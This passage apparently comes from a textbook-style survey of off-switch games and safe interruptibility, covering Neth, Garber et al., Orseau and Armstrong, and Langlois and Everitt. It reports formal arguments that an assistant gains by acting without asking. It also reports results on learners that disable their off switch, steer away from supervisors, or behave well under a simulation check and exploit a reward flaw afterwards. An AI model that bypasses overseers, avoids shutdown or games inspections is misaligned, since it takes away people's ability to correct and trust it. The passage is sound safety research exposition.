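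Even a robot with a good model may do better by disobeying. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that obeying an imperfect human can reduce performance. Suppose an attentive supervisor with β = 1 has let the robot through two puddles and stops it at a third that looks identical. Given all three decisions, the probability that crossing is good is 0.99, so obeying gives up 1.95 on average. If the third puddle is identical, the stop was almost certainly a slip. But the supervisor may have seen bleach in it, and a robot that has no candidate objective involving bleach can't distinguish the two cases. Obeying a needless stop loses at most 2 here, while overriding a justified one could lose far more, which is a good argument for obeying unless the robot's model has proved reliable.

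Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for an assistant to act without asking. In his example, adapted from Russell, an assistant considers booking a hotel whose value to its user it believes is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so an error rate above about 1.2 percent makes booking without asking the better choice. The errors could come from a noisy microphone, but they could also come from users who deceive themselves about what they want, which is harder to fix.

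Neth's assistant would still choose to hear the answer, but not to be bound by it. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, provided it can use the information however it likes. Deferring means obeying even when the answer is probably wrong. Neth adds that a system might not even seek the answer. Good's theorem assumes that the system maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, but exact updating is computationally intractable. Systems built to give extra weight to the worst case can also rationally turn down free information, because it might mislead them. This is a problem for the cautious planners of *Inverse Reward Design*, which seemed safer because they considered the worst plausible objective.

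Designers could respond by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation and found that it strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but, past a certain point, made the robot less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and it lost more value from extra waiting when it had more actions to choose from.

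### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the AI see different parts of the situation. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

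| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code. Running it has an average payoff of −1 for a user with version 1.0, who refuses, and +2 for a user with version 2.0, who agrees, so the overall average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 7/4, because the user no longer blocks legacy code on version 1.0. This is the best the two can do together, so the assistant should sometimes bypass the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

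Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these cases, more information doesn't reliably lead to more deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits for a user who knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the full number, the assistant stops waiting for one kind of code. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it defer less. But if it can tell the user everything it has seen, always deferring is again among the best policies.

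This supports showing the supervisor the robot's planned path and what its sensors have picked up. But in these games, bypassing the human is good for the human by construction, because the human and the robot have the same payoff. A robot that has inferred the wrong objective would decide whether to bypass the human in the same way, but using the wrong payoffs.

Two proposals therefore don't rely on uncertainty for deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game and shows that a small set of utilities specified by the designers is enough to guarantee that the assistant accepts correction. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the original off-switch game as a special case with one round, an AI repeatedly chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight. It learns to ask where the rewards make asking worthwhile,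 so deference depends on rewards again, and the designers have to get those rewards right.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Rewards can teach a robot to avoid stops even when nobody intends it. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner still considers the outdoor work more important.

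Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people interrupt it. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own policy, as though it had chosen the imposed action itself. Whether the learner is safely interruptible then depends on how it values the next step.

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, show the difference. Both estimate the value of an action as its reward plus γ times the value of what follows. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will follow, while Sarsa uses the action that actually followed. Suppose the delivery robot enters corridor A, where its best next step is worth 10, but half the time the supervisor makes it turn back, which is worth 0. Corridor B is worth 6, and γ = 0.9. Q-learning values entering corridor A at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and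 keeps choosing it. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average and switches to corridor B, which avoids the supervisor.

A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified version updates its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed. For both algorithms, the proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can't be certain to succeed at first, though their probability of success can rise towards 1 over time. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment.

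This protection works only if stops don't affect the reward. Q-learning ignores who chose the next action, but it would still learn to avoid the −1 labels in *RLIF*. It would also learn to avoid stops that end the run, as stops did for Kendall and colleagues' car.

A safely interruptible robot neither resists stops nor learns from them. Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers have written the correct reward function. If the delivery robot's reward function omits water, the robot would need a separate process that uses the stops as evidence to revise that function.

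### Learners that work around overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to any rule that replaces a learner's chosen action. They distinguished two ways a learner can get round such a rule. It can steer towards situations where overrides are less likely, for example by hiding or disabling its off switch. It can also change its behaviour so that the overseer has less reason to step in, for example by appearing harmless when inspected.

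Q-learning and the modified Sarsa have neither incentive. Ordinary Sarsa has only the first, because it takes into account future overrides but not an override of its current action. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, have both.

An experiment with a simple form of oversight showed how much this matters. The learner could do a task in a simulation for a reward of 0 or in reality for a reward of 2. In either place, it could earn one more point by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Before the learner acted in reality, a supervisor checked what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the learner received a reward of −3. The results were the same in all 100 training runs.

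| Learner | Where it chose to work | In the simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves properly | Exploits | 3 |

The learner with the highest reward had learned to pass the check and misbehave afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider the learners with the lowest reward arguably the best, because their visible failures revealed the flaw in the reward function.

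In two small gridworlds, the algorithms that ignored overrides also ignored damage to their control over their own actions. In one gridworld, the learner could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which some of its actions would be random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A learning algorithm can't tell whether a supervisor or damage is changing its actions, so it takes account of both or neither.

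For a delivery robot, the equivalent of whisky might be a puddle that leaves its wheels slipping for the next ten minutes. The designers can make Q-learning treat slips and stops differently by choosing which action to log. For a slip, they log the action the robot chose, so Q-learning treats the slip as part of how the world responds and learns to avoid it. For a stop, they log the action the supervisor imposed, so Q-learning ignores the stop. This works only when the change to the robot's action depends on what the robot would do in its current state. It fails when an overseer inspects the whole policy, as in the simulation check.
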